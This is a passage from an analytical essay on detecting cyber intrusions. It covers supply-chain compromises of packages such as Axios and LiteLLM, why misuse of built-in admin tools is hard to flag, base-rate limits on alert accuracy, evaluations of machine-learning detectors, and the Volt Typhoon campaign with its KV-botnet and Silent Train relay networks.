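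Automated scanners now watch the main sites that distribute open-source packages, and they can be very fast. The Axios attackers put their malware in a separate package that the new Axios version would install automatically. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* reports that the security company Socket's scanner flagged that package within six minutes. The attackers could still release the tampered Axios about 15 minutes later because a warning from an outside company did not block publication. PyPI, by contrast, lets reports from trusted researchers trigger an automatic quarantine. It quarantined malicious versions of another package, Telnyx, this way, but they were still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

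Some malware stays on these sites for far longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023 on npm, which also distributes Axios. Together, the packages had 40,000 downloads in about three years, whereas Axios has around 100 million a week. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys to Unlock Hidden* (The Hacker News, December 2026) describes malware that stayed locked until another package supplied the key. A scanner that examines each package separately could easily miss it. Generative AI may make scanning harder still. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's warning that generative AI helps these hackers disguise malware in trusted packages.

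### When hours are too long

The two cases at the bottom of the table were found within hours, which is a success compared with SolarWinds, but the damage also happened within hours. The tampered version of Axios was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after release and confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its customers. The malware then removed its traces. UNU, the United Nations University, warned that anyone who inspected the installed files afterwards would find them clean, and advised checking network and build logs instead.

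The attackers also interfered with the warnings. Users who noticed the Axios compromise posted reports on the project's public page, and the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete those reports. Another project member, who still had a working account, pointed out the deletions and contacted npm. In the LiteLLM case, someone closed the public report as "not planned", and hundreds of automated accounts filled the discussion with spam.

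The short times in the table also leave out what the attackers did before the malicious release. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the theft of LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March to an attack five days earlier on Trivy, a tool that developers use to check software for security flaws. The Hacker News (2018) reported that the CCleaner attackers first entered Piriform's network on 11 March 2017, using remote-support software to reach a developer's unattended computer at five in the morning. That was about six months before Morphisec's warning.

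A second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, shows the same gap between release and intrusion. The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, but the attackers had got in with a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. The company noticed at the time and deleted the file, but never cancelled the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attackers were running jobs to steal passwords inside the project's code repository 11 days before the release (Zanki, 2026, *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*). Detection therefore took hours if counted from the release, about 11 days from those jobs, or five months from the key's exposure.

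Removing the package didn't end the attack either. By then users had downloaded it about 49,000 times, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attackers were trying stolen cloud logins. These quickly discovered cases are therefore weaker evidence than their discovery times suggest for the claim that defenders notice intrusions before harm is done.

### What checks on software builds can catch

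A basic check would have stopped some attacks. Older versions of Notepad++'s updater did not properly verify that a download came from Notepad++, so the attackers only had to redirect the request. Since version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025, the updater has checked the download's signature and stopped if the check fails. In April 2021, a similar check exposed tampering at Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* credits the discovery to a user who noticed that a downloaded script's fingerprint did not match the expected one.

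These checks fail when attackers control the build or the signing key, as they did with X_Trader and SolarWinds. Reproducible builds are meant to catch some of these attacks. A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit. Other people can then build the program and compare the result with the official one. If an attacker has altered the official program on the build server, the two will differ. This could have exposed the CCleaner backdoor, but only if outsiders had been able to get the source code and someone had made the comparison.

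Reproducible builds would not have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor, because they show only that a program matches its source. Two people who started from the same release archive would both have built the backdoor, and their programs would have matched. Comparing the archive with the public code would have revealed the extra instruction. But release archives often contain automatically generated files that the public code lacks, so someone would still have had to work out that this difference was malicious.

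A signed build record, or attestation, shows which source code and build system produced a package, so users can tell when a release did not come through the project's usual process. In March the LiteLLM attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, and FutureSearch found no matching release in the project's public code. A missing build record would have warned users who expected one. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that supports these records and replaces long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack.

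In October the attackers used the official release process instead. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) states that the project's own release pipeline published the malicious version, and a post on a Korean programming forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), notes that the pipeline signed it. In such a case, an accurate build record can still give users false reassurance. PyPI had also advised projects to require a person's approval before each release. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen credentials both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. In November attackers also abused the release process of Ethersphere, a cryptocurrency-related project, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026).

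Users can also protect themselves by waiting to install new releases. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version. It suggests a "cooldown", a setting that blocks any release published within, for example, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Axios, which were all removed within hours. It would not have helped against CCleaner or XZ Utils. PyPI also warns that cooldowns can delay urgent security fixes unless users make exceptions for them.

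A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the problem during the wait. If every user had waited three days in March, FutureSearch's engineer would not have installed LiteLLM that morning and the computer would not have crashed. Scanners and researchers would have had to find the malware by examining the package. They would probably have found the Axios malware in time, since a scanner needed only six minutes, but the eight npm packages from 2023 onwards suggest that three days would not always be enough.

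## Why the use of ordinary tools is hard to flag

In the supply-chain cases, analysts who found the attackers' code could show that it was hostile. An intruder who uses a system's built-in tools may leave no such code, so defenders have to judge from the activity itself whether it is an attack.

### The same tool leaves the same records

The water company might keep all its staff accounts in one central database, which an administrator copies once a month as a backup, using a tool that comes with Windows. An intruder who has stolen the administrator's password can make the same copy with the same tool and then extract other people's passwords from it. In both cases the log lists the tool, the account, the machine and the time, and the tool's fingerprint and digital signature are genuine because it is the same file.

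Only the context differs. The administrator makes the copy on the first Sunday of the month, from a particular office computer, and moves it to the backup server. The intruder might make it on a Wednesday night from a computer in the billing department. The order of events can also help. Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that listing the users, reading the system's settings and copying the account database can each be innocent but together may be the steps of an attack. The order is still only a clue, since an administrator repairing a broken server at night might do the same things in the same order.

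Sometimes an analyst can learn more from the exact wording of a command. In *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show pairs of nearly identical commands from their work at Google. In one pair, both commands open a network connection in the same way, but one only tests the connection, while the other gives someone at the far end control of the machine. An expert can tell these two apart by reading them, but reading doesn't help with the database backup, because the administrator and the intruder may type exactly the same command. An analyst who found the Wednesday copy would have to ask the administrator about it, as FireEye's staff did with the second device.

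### What defenders lack

*Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (2024) explains why defenders so often miss this kind of activity. CISA and other American agencies wrote it with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand, and published it alongside a warning about Volt Typhoon. They drew on real investigations and on the work of red teams, who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences.

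Many organisations don't have the records they would need to tell an intruder's work from an administrator's. They leave logging on its default settings, which usually omit the necessary details. Some software makers charge extra for fuller logs. Routers and similar devices have little storage and soon overwrite old entries, and some intruders delete entries. CISA therefore recommends copying all logs to a separate central system where nobody can change them.

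Others have the records but no baseline, a description of normal activity to compare them with. A useful baseline for the water company would list which tools each administrator uses, at what hours, on which machines and in what order. Security staff often can't write one because they work separately from the IT staff whose habits it would describe. This separation also slows their investigations of suspicious activity. In large organisations an investigation can take several months, during which the intruder can gain more access.

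Security teams can also get more alerts than they can read. Vulnerability scanners and automatic maintenance accounts routinely do things that would be suspicious if a person did them. Unless someone adjusts the detection software to expect this activity, the resulting alerts bury the important ones. But it is easy to exempt too much. Administrators tire of having their tools blocked and ask for exceptions, and red teams have found exceptions so broad that an intruder could use the same tools to move between machines without setting off an alert.

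Better-run organisations have these problems too. CISA (2023) described a red-team test of an organisation with "a mature cyber posture" whose staff detected nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. An extra login check kept the testers out of one sensitive system, but it didn't alert staff to the intrusion. CISA tested a large federal agency in the same year, and according to SecurityWeek, the agency had still not noticed after five months and the testers had to tell it. These tests show that defenders can miss an intruder who is no longer trying to hide, but not how much of the failure was due to living off the land, because red teams use other techniques besides built-in tools.

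### Why most alerts are false

Even an organisation with complete logs, a good baseline and well-adjusted software faces a mathematical problem, because hostile events are extremely rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson showed how much this rarity limits a detector. The base rate is the share of all events that are hostile, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging what an alert means.

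A security analyst looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is that the event behind it is hostile. Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, gives the answer:

P(hostile | alert) = P(alert | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(alert)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". P(alert | hostile) is the share of hostile events that the detector catches, and P(hostile) is the base rate. P(alert) is the share of all events that cause an alert, whether rightly or wrongly:

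P(alert) = P(alert | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(alert | harmless) × P(harmless)

P(alert | harmless) is the false-positive rate.

Suppose a network has 10 million events a day and 10 of them are hostile, a base rate of one in a million. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will produce about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in 1,000 is true.

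For half the alerts to be true, the detector can raise only about 10 false alerts a day, a false-positive rate of about one in a million. The table shows the results for false-positive rates in between, assuming the detector still catches 99% of hostile events.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
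| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 50% |

These figures depend almost entirely on how often the detector flags harmless events. Catching more hostile events barely changes them. A detector that caught all 10 would average 0.1 more true alerts a day.

Axelsson's example was a small office with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting 10 entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alerts would be true.

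These proportions matter because people stop believing alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar places suggested that most would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. By that standard, even the bottom row of the table is barely good enough. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. Momeni and colleagues report that Google's systems can produce 250 billion log entries a day, 250,000 times as many as in Axelsson's office.

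### How machine-learning detectors perform

A detector that learns from examples might separate hostile from harmless events better than hand-written rules. Published results often look good, but many come from tests in which attacks are far more common than in a real network.

Shoeb and colleagues trained their detector, SENTINEL, on 7,049 Windows commands, about one in 16 of which was malicious. It caught 81.8% of the malicious commands at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same rate as in the worked example. At that rate, if one event in a million were hostile, only about one alert in 1,200 would be correct.

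The researchers also tested SENTINEL on 50 commands that Volt Typhoon had used, which they had kept out of the training data, and 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. SENTINEL caught 94% of the hostile commands but also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. This false alarm rate would be lower on ordinary activity, because the researchers chose harmless commands that resembled the attacks. It is still the more relevant figure for living off the land, where the difficulty is telling hostile and harmless uses of the same tool apart. The sample is small, and the researchers note that about a quarter of the hostile commands resembled ones in the training data.

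The same test shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. Two older types of model were more than 98% accurate on the original collection, where most commands were harmless, but caught only 50% and 58% of Volt Typhoon's commands. In the worked example, a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.9999% of events correctly.

*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) reports a larger and more realistic test. Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, re-examined three well-known detectors of lateral movement, the stage at which an intruder moves from machine to machine. The test used data from 58 days of activity on Los Alamos National Laboratory's network, including a red-team exercise. Of the 369.6 million logins evaluated, 702 were labelled malicious, or about one in 526,000.

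The best detector, Argus, scored 98.4% on AUC, the probability that a detector will rate a randomly chosen malicious event as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50%. But Argus's average precision, the share of alerts that are true averaged over stricter and looser settings, was only 0.09%. Its developers had reported 32%. Their test kept only one type of login, which happened to be the type the red team used, and left out much of the harmless activity. A defender couldn't filter the data this way, because nobody knows in advance which type of login an intruder will use.

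Scoring methods can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) checked the published output of ThreaTrace, a detector whose reported precision was 93.8%. Only seven of its 994 alarms were for items labelled as part of the attack. The reported score also gave credit for attack-related items close to an alarm. An alarm near an attack may well help an investigator, but a reader would take 93.8% precision to mean that about 930 of the 994 alarms were for parts of the attack.

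Detectors usually do worse on networks they were not trained on. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading detectors with data from customers of two commercial security services. These detectors learn how programs, files and network connections normally interact on a machine, and flag departures from that. Their average AUC was about 87% when they were trained on the Windows test machine that the researchers later attacked. It fell to 60% when they were trained on a different Windows machine, and to 49%, no better than guessing, when they were trained on a Linux machine. The attacks involved malware, so an intruder who used only built-in tools would probably be even harder to detect.

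The five detectors also had trouble with harmless change. On one customer's machine, where new programs and files appeared every day, three of them flagged more than 23% of items although no attack was happening. About half of the false alarms from two detectors came from activity that was normal but rare. Others came from activity that was entirely new to the machine, such as downloading a large number of images during an online meeting.

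In another case, the intruder was on the machine before anyone installed a detector, so the training data already included the attack. Four of the five detectors did about as well as guessing. The fifth, Nodlink, still found about 11 of the malicious processes, or 95%, because they were rare even in the contaminated training data. It also raised around 1,500 false alarms.

Simpler models have the same weakness. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a model that was at least 95% accurate on network attacks from its training dataset but less than 40% accurate on attacks from another dataset.

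Some evidence suggests that a detector doesn't need to be trained on each network. Larroche (2025), in *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model*, used a general model that predicts missing links in many kinds of networks and had never been trained on security data. Given a record of past connections, the model rated how unlikely new ones were. It beat Argus on most measures, even though Argus had been trained on the networks in question, but both missed most of the intruder's moves.

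### How defenders can improve the odds

The base-rate argument treats each event separately, but an intruder usually has to do many things, and defenders can find the intruder by catching any one of them. If an intrusion consists of 10 events and a detector has a 30% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, it has about a 97% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Defenders can therefore make the detector much stricter about what it flags, so that it misses most hostile events but raises far fewer false alarms.

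Google's staff set their detector's threshold according to how many cases a day they can investigate. For living off the land, the system starts with about 6 billion log entries a day. Deliberately loose rules reduce these to 2,000, and a machine-learning model reduces those to fewer than one. Once duplicates are removed, analysts receive 0.15 cases a day, or about one a week. The false-positive rate is therefore far below one in a million, so the low base rate of attacks doesn't rule out a usable detector.

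Momeni and colleagues don't report how many attacks the system misses in daily use, and they left the fairly new living-off-the-land detector out of their results on precision over time. The calculation above also assumed that misses are independent, but a detector that misses one quiet use of a tool will probably miss the next one for the same reason.

They have better evidence that analysts' feedback helps. On a year of commands, they compared a fixed model with one that they retrained daily on the results of analysts' past investigations, which in effect taught it what was normal at Google. Both looked for commands that give an outsider control of a machine. The fixed model found 43 cases and raised 107 false alarms. The retrained model found the same 43 and 10 more, with 30 false alarms.

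Defenders can also combine weak signals. If two detectors each wrongly flag one harmless event in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same harmless event only once in a million. In the worked example, that would make half the alerts true. But real mistakes are seldom unrelated. The administrator repairing a server at night may set off three detectors at once, because the hour is odd, the machine is unfamiliar and the tool is rarely used.

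A common way to combine signals is to look for several unusual connections that share a machine, since intruders often use one computer to reach others. In Larroche's 2025 study, this raised the share of distinct hostile connections detected at Los Alamos from 14% to 18%, assuming analysts checked the 10 most suspicious connections every hour. It hardly helped on a second, simulated network. Larroche split that network's activity into six-minute periods, which probably separated related connections.

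Larroche argues that finding even 5% of an intruder's moves can be enough, because an analyst who has found one can trace the rest. But on the simulated network, finding 6% meant checking 10 connections every six minutes, or 2,400 a day, which few security teams could do. Slow intruders are also hard to detect. SENTINEL analyzes at most five commands together, all from the same hour, and FireEye's intruders sometimes stayed away for a week.

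Grouping can also save work after alerts appear. Xiao and colleagues grouped similar processes so that an analyst could examine one from each group, which cut the number of items to check by about two-thirds. Treating very frequent processes as harmless reduced Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10%.

Decoys avoid much of the problem. A defender can create a fake password, file or server that no honest user has any reason to touch, and raise an alert whenever someone does. Harmless activity will rarely trigger the alert, so most alerts should be real. The alert depends on what the intruder touches, so it works the same whether they use malware or an administrator's tool.

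Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been testing decoys that it hopes to use across the country. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports plans for at least two million fake credentials and similar items, 200,000 simple decoys in cloud systems and 20,000 inside organisations' own networks. It adds that 90% of organisations prefer to keep their decoys secret, although evidence suggests that intruders become less confident when they know a company has them.

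ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* describes the results of cyber deception so far as positive but warns of a false sense of security. According to ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy*, an organisation's own automated systems can set off decoys, and attackers can recognise and avoid badly designed ones. A decoy also won't detect an intruder who already knows which real file they want and goes straight to it.

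The remaining approach is to restrict the use of ordinary tools so that misuse is easier to notice. CISA recommends choosing a small set of administrative tools, logging their use in detail, and blocking or raising an alert on all others. It also advises allowlisting (letting only approved programs run) and giving administrators dedicated computers for their most sensitive work. If the water company allowed database backups from only one machine, a copy made in the billing department would stand out.

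This raises the share of events that are hostile. Suppose restrictions cut the harmless events the detector has to judge from 10 million a day to 10,000, while the 10 hostile ones remain. The original detector, with its false-positive rate of 0.1%, would then raise about 10 false alerts a day alongside its 10 true ones, so half its alerts would be true without any improvement in the detector.

Restrictions are a nuisance for administrators, which is one reason so many organisations have broad exceptions instead. Restrictions also can't cover everything, because somebody has to be able to make the backup. An intruder who took over the permitted machine and waited for the backup on the first Sunday of the month would again look like the administrator. CISA states that there is "no foolproof solution" to living off the land.

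## Years inside infrastructure networks: Volt Typhoon

CISA and its partners published their guidance on living off the land together with a warning about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that relies almost entirely on that technique. Microsoft, which named the group, and five governments say it works for the Chinese state. The group has broken into American power and water utilities, telecoms companies and transport operators, and in some cases kept its access for years. US officials said in December 2023 that it had disrupted nothing, and later accounts describe no outages either. Defenders therefore had to find it without visible damage to prompt a search.

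### What governments and companies have disclosed

The group became publicly known on 24 May 2023, when Microsoft (2023) reported that it had been active since mid-2021. It had targeted organisations in Guam, an American island in the western Pacific with large military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. The victims included utilities, communications companies, manufacturers, builders, shipping firms and government bodies. Microsoft judged "with moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The company said it wanted others to investigate too because it could not see some of the group's activity.

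On the same day, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) issued a joint advisory. As Lostri (2023) summarised it, they warned that the group relied on built-in network administration tools and that similar techniques could work against targets worldwide.

The fullest official account is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from CISA, NSA and the FBI that draws on their own investigations at victims. The agencies confirmed break-ins to the office networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. In some of these networks, they found signs that the group had kept its access for "at least five years". That puts the first break-ins no later than early 2019, more than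 two years before the start date Microsoft had given. The agencies named none of these victims, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

Nobody knows how many victims there are. In December 2023 Spectrum News (2023) repeated a Washington Post report that the hackers had entered about two dozen critical organisations over the past year. A month earlier, the FBI had told the manager of a Massachusetts utility that the utility was one of about 200 victims. When reporters asked for a total in 2024, officials said any number was "likely an underestimate", according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. The chair of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing said the total is uncertain because the hackers work in a way designed to avoid detection and are not trying to steal data or make systems fail immediately.

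### Why the agencies expect disruption

The American agencies said with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning. They believed it wanted to be able to move from office computers to operational technology and interrupt services during a crisis or war. They based this judgement on which organisations the group chose and what it did inside them, and have not published an intercepted order or plan.

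Some victims were small organisations that provide a critical service to a larger organisation or an important place. Tim Haugh, who led the NSA and US Cyber Command until April 2025, argued in CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* that access to one small utility gave China no economic advantage or foreign intelligence. He concluded that the access was useful only for a crisis or conflict, and added that trouble at home could distract the United States from a confrontation in the Pacific.

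The group's behaviour after a break-in also seemed odd for spies. Once it had stolen real accounts, it explored the network and then did very little except return over several years to check and renew its access. At one organisation it probably copied the central database of accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. At another it took the database twice in nine months. An old copy loses value as staff change their passwords, so someone who plans to get in on an unknown future date needs a fresh one. A patient spy would also need current passwords, so the agencies' argument depends more on the observation, which security companies also made, that the group stole passwords and studied the network but did not take other data.

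The most direct evidence concerns operational technology, where CISA, NSA and FBI reported that the intruders had tried manufacturers' default passwords. In some cases they had stolen logins that worked on this equipment. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and were in a position to move on to a second. The agencies thought such access could allow the intruders to interfere with the cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls. Two months earlier, officials had said the intrusions had not affected industrial control systems. Both statements can be true if the intruders reached the control system without changing anything, or if investigators found that case after the officials spoke.

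If the agencies are right, defenders discovered Volt Typhoon before it did what it had broken in to do, as the strongest version of the claim under test predicts. But this was partly because the group was waiting. By the time anyone publicly named it in May 2023, it had been inside some networks for about four years. If a crisis over Taiwan had begun in 2022, the group might have attacked victims who did not know it was in their networks, although nobody outside the group can say how much damage it could have done.

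### Littleton, Massachusetts

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supply two towns with about 15,000 people in total. The utility generates no electricity and owns no transmission lines. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, is one of the few people to have described a Volt Typhoon intrusion from the victim's side.

Lawler says the FBI rang him on Friday 17 November 2023, just before Thanksgiving week. The agent said the utility was one of about 200 victims and asked him to click on a link the agent would email to his personal address. Lawler thought it was a scam. He told the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, that he rang the local FBI office to check and still wasn't convinced. Lyons, who interviewed him for The Register, adds that the same agent answered. The following Monday, federal officials arrived at his office with a document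 about Volt Typhoon.

The intruders had entered through a flaw in a firewall. Its maker, Fortinet, had fixed the flaw in December 2022, but as of August 2023 the outside company that managed Littleton's systems had not installed the fix. An administrator's login gave access to the whole network, and the utility did not regularly change the passwords of important systems. According to CBS News, the intruders stole logins and posed as an employee, without installing any malware.

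Investigators traced the intrusion back to February 2023. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* gives the length in its title, and Patrick Miller (2025) told a US government commission that the group went undetected for over 300 days. These figures look slightly too high for the time undetected. Even if the intrusion began on 1 February, the FBI called only 289 days later. The figures may count the days until the intruders lost their access in December. The group went undetected for even less time if the FBI knew about the intrusion for some time before it called.

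Dragos, an industrial security company, was already installing sensors on the network that runs Littleton's equipment, under a government-funded programme. Lyons dates the first sensors to August 2023, and Lawler told the American Public Power Association that they had been in place for a month or two before the call. After the call, Dragos sped up the installation and found the intruders moving between machines close to the operational technology. The sensors also showed traffic to China that should not have been there. Littleton may therefore have had records of the intrusion for weeks before anyone understood them, and Miller says the utility discovered the breach only because of the FBI's warning.

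Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. Miller says they infiltrated the operational technology, while Dragos places them near it. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a magazine article on the case, says the separation of Littleton's networks kept them out, which is hard to reconcile with Lawler's statement that an administrator's login opened everything. No account describes them operating any equipment. A Dragos expert told The Record that they were seeking operating procedures and data on the layout of the grid, but Lawler told Lyons he would not say that anything related to the substation or engineering had been compromised. They may have looked for this material without getting it, or Lawler may have meant "compromised" more narrowly.

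Federal officials then asked Littleton to leave the firewall unrepaired so that they could watch the intruders. Lawler said this made him more uneasy than anything before it, because if something went wrong, the utility would have knowingly left itself open. He agreed because other utilities had been hit too. For about a month, the authorities deliberately let the intrusion continue. A week before Christmas, the intruders were off the network, and the utility repaired the firewall. It also rebuilt the entire network to avoid copying over a hidden way back in.

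### How the group avoids notice

According to CISA, the NSA and the FBI, Volt Typhoon studies an organisation before breaking into it, learning the layout of the network, the security measures, the names of key IT staff and how people normally behave. In some cases it may have used stolen accounts only during working hours to avoid alerts about night-time logins. After one break-in, the intruders saved records of successful logins, apparently to learn who normally logged in and when, a baseline that many defenders lack.

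The group usually gets in through edge devices. It often uses published attack methods, but it can also find and exploit zero-days. It then connects through the victim's own VPN, the encrypted connection that employees use from home, so that its sessions look like those of remote staff. Its theft of the account database resembles the water company's monthly backup, and both use tools that come with Windows. The group then tries to crack the passwords in the stolen copy on its own computers, where the victim cannot see the wrong guesses.

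Defenders facing these methods have to judge the use of ordinary tools by its context, but the intruders do leave some evidence. Microsoft saw operators repeat and adjust their commands as if they were experimenting. The group also deletes selected logs, but in one case the firewall's crash records still showed signs of the original break-in. In another, investigators found a server's history of typed commands and the trace of a file that the intruders had deleted. These cases support fairly well the claim that intrusions leave evidence for later, though the investigators already had a reason to examine those machines when they found it.

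### The KV-botnet

Microsoft told Volt Typhoon's victims to look for successful logins from unusual addresses. The group makes these logins harder to spot by sending its traffic through a relay network, a chain of hijacked devices, many of them routers in homes and small offices. The victim sees only the address of the last device. If that device is in the same region as the victim, the login may look like that of an employee working from home.

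On 13 December 2023, Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American internet carrier Lumen Technologies, described one such network, which it called the KV-botnet. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices under common control. Lumen could see which addresses exchanged traffic across its part of the internet. While tracking a different set of hijacked devices, the researchers noticed that a small-business firewall had exchanged a large amount of data with an internet provider in Guam over several days in July 2022, for no obvious reason. They followed the firewall's connections to other devices and found the chains.

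The botnet had two main parts. One averaged about 800 devices a month and searched the internet for possible targets. The other, used against the most valuable targets, usually had fewer than 100. Most of the devices were so old that their makers no longer issued security fixes. The malware in the second part existed only in a device's working memory and disappeared when the device was restarted. The operators infected new devices from a server that they opened for only about an hour at a time, at irregular intervals.

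Black Lotus Labs concluded that Volt Typhoon was at least one of the botnet's users. Volt Typhoon and the botnet had used the same devices as relays, and the botnet's activity dropped after the disclosures of 24 May 2023 and picked up again in August. The botnet's operators worked from Chinese internet addresses during Chinese working hours.

In December 2023 the FBI got a court's permission to delete the malware from hundreds of American routers and cut them off from the botnet's controllers. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the protection was temporary because restarting a router would undo it and leave the device open to reinfection. The FBI therefore urged owners to replace their old routers.

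A judge signed the first warrant on 6 December, and the operators noticed within days. On 8 December they worked for eight hours straight to win back their devices. Over the next few days they targeted more than 2,100 firewalls of one Netgear range, about a third of all those on the internet, according to Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet*. Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the operators' servers, and in January it did the same for their backup servers. By February 2024 the researchers judged the main part of the botnet dead, although the part that searched for targets still had about 650 devices.

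### Silent Train

The group had a replacement for the KV-botnet before the FBI acted. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) describes a second way of relaying traffic, and the group used it more after losing the botnet. The researchers first saw this method in regular use in November 2023 and tracked it for three years before publishing their findings in October 2026.

For each operation, the hackers take over a few routers, internet-connected gadgets and company machines and link them into a chain, reserving particular types of device for particular positions. According to Kim Zetter's *Silent Train* (2026), they use each chain once, against a single target, and build another even if they want to return to that target later. They often stay in the victim's network for only a few hours or minutes before erasing their traces and leaving. Mike Horka, who led the research, told Kapko (2026),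 in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that the hackers could build a new chain in less than two minutes and that their sessions averaged roughly four hours.

An address found at one victim is therefore little help to other victims, as in the SolarWinds operation. A takedown like the FBI's would also achieve less. Horka said "there isn't one network to take down", since the hackers can find more devices after some are removed.

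A hacker can keep access for years while making only short visits like these. One who logs in for four hours, leaves, and returns six months later with the same password has had access for six months but has been active for only four hours. As at FireEye, detection software would have little evidence to work with, and nobody watching the network between visits would see an intruder. In these cases, a long dwell time mostly measures how long the hacker was able to get back in.

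The group's choice of targets also gave defenders fewer chances to detect it. Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, reports that the group went after the systems companies use to manage their computers and networks, including software for controlling employees' PCs and for directing traffic between offices. Like SolarWinds' Orion, such a system already has access to much of the network, so an intruder who controls it can skip most of the movement from machine to machine that would otherwise give defenders their best chances of detection. Investigators found stolen logins, malicious programs that existed only in memory, and misuse of the systems' own features for controlling computers and transferring files. In several cases the hackers had erased or changed the logs.

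According to Black Lotus Labs, the victims included telecoms companies, defence contractors, satellite operators, universities with military ties, and operators of water, energy and transport systems. Citing sources, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that Energy Department facilities were also victims.

Lumen detected the group despite this secrecy. Over the three years, its researchers notified hundreds of victims, and the investigations that followed helped uncover four confirmed zero-days and one likely one. The confirmed flaws were in the management products Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. Such a flaw is much harder for the hackers to replace than a router, and once the product's maker knows about it, the maker can fix it for every customer.

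Lumen's success shows that some intrusions are easier to detect from outside the victim's network. The utility's staff see one successful login from an ordinary address. A carrier may see that the same address was exchanging traffic with another hijacked device a moment earlier, and can compare this with what happens to other customers. But a carrier needs to know roughly what to look for, and few organisations can see as much of the internet as Lumen. Horka warned that his team's observations did not cover all of the group's activity. Lumen also sells security services, so it has an interest in advertising how much it can see.

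A carrier may still detect a break-in only after it has happened. In August 2024 Lumen's Black Lotus Labs reported that hackers had exploited the Versa flaw at four American victims and one elsewhere, starting no later than 12 June. The victims provided internet access or managed other companies' IT, so the hackers might have used them to reach many more networks. The first known break-in came about two months or more before this public warning, though Lumen may have warned the victims privately sooner.

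Black Lotus Labs writes that it "quietly disrupted" Silent Train during these years. It probably had a good reason for the secrecy, since the KV-botnet's operators had responded within days to the FBI's takedown. An early announcement might have led the group to change its methods before the researchers had found its other victims. But the secrecy also meant that organisations Lumen had not identified could not look for this pattern themselves until October 2026.

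### What remains in dispute

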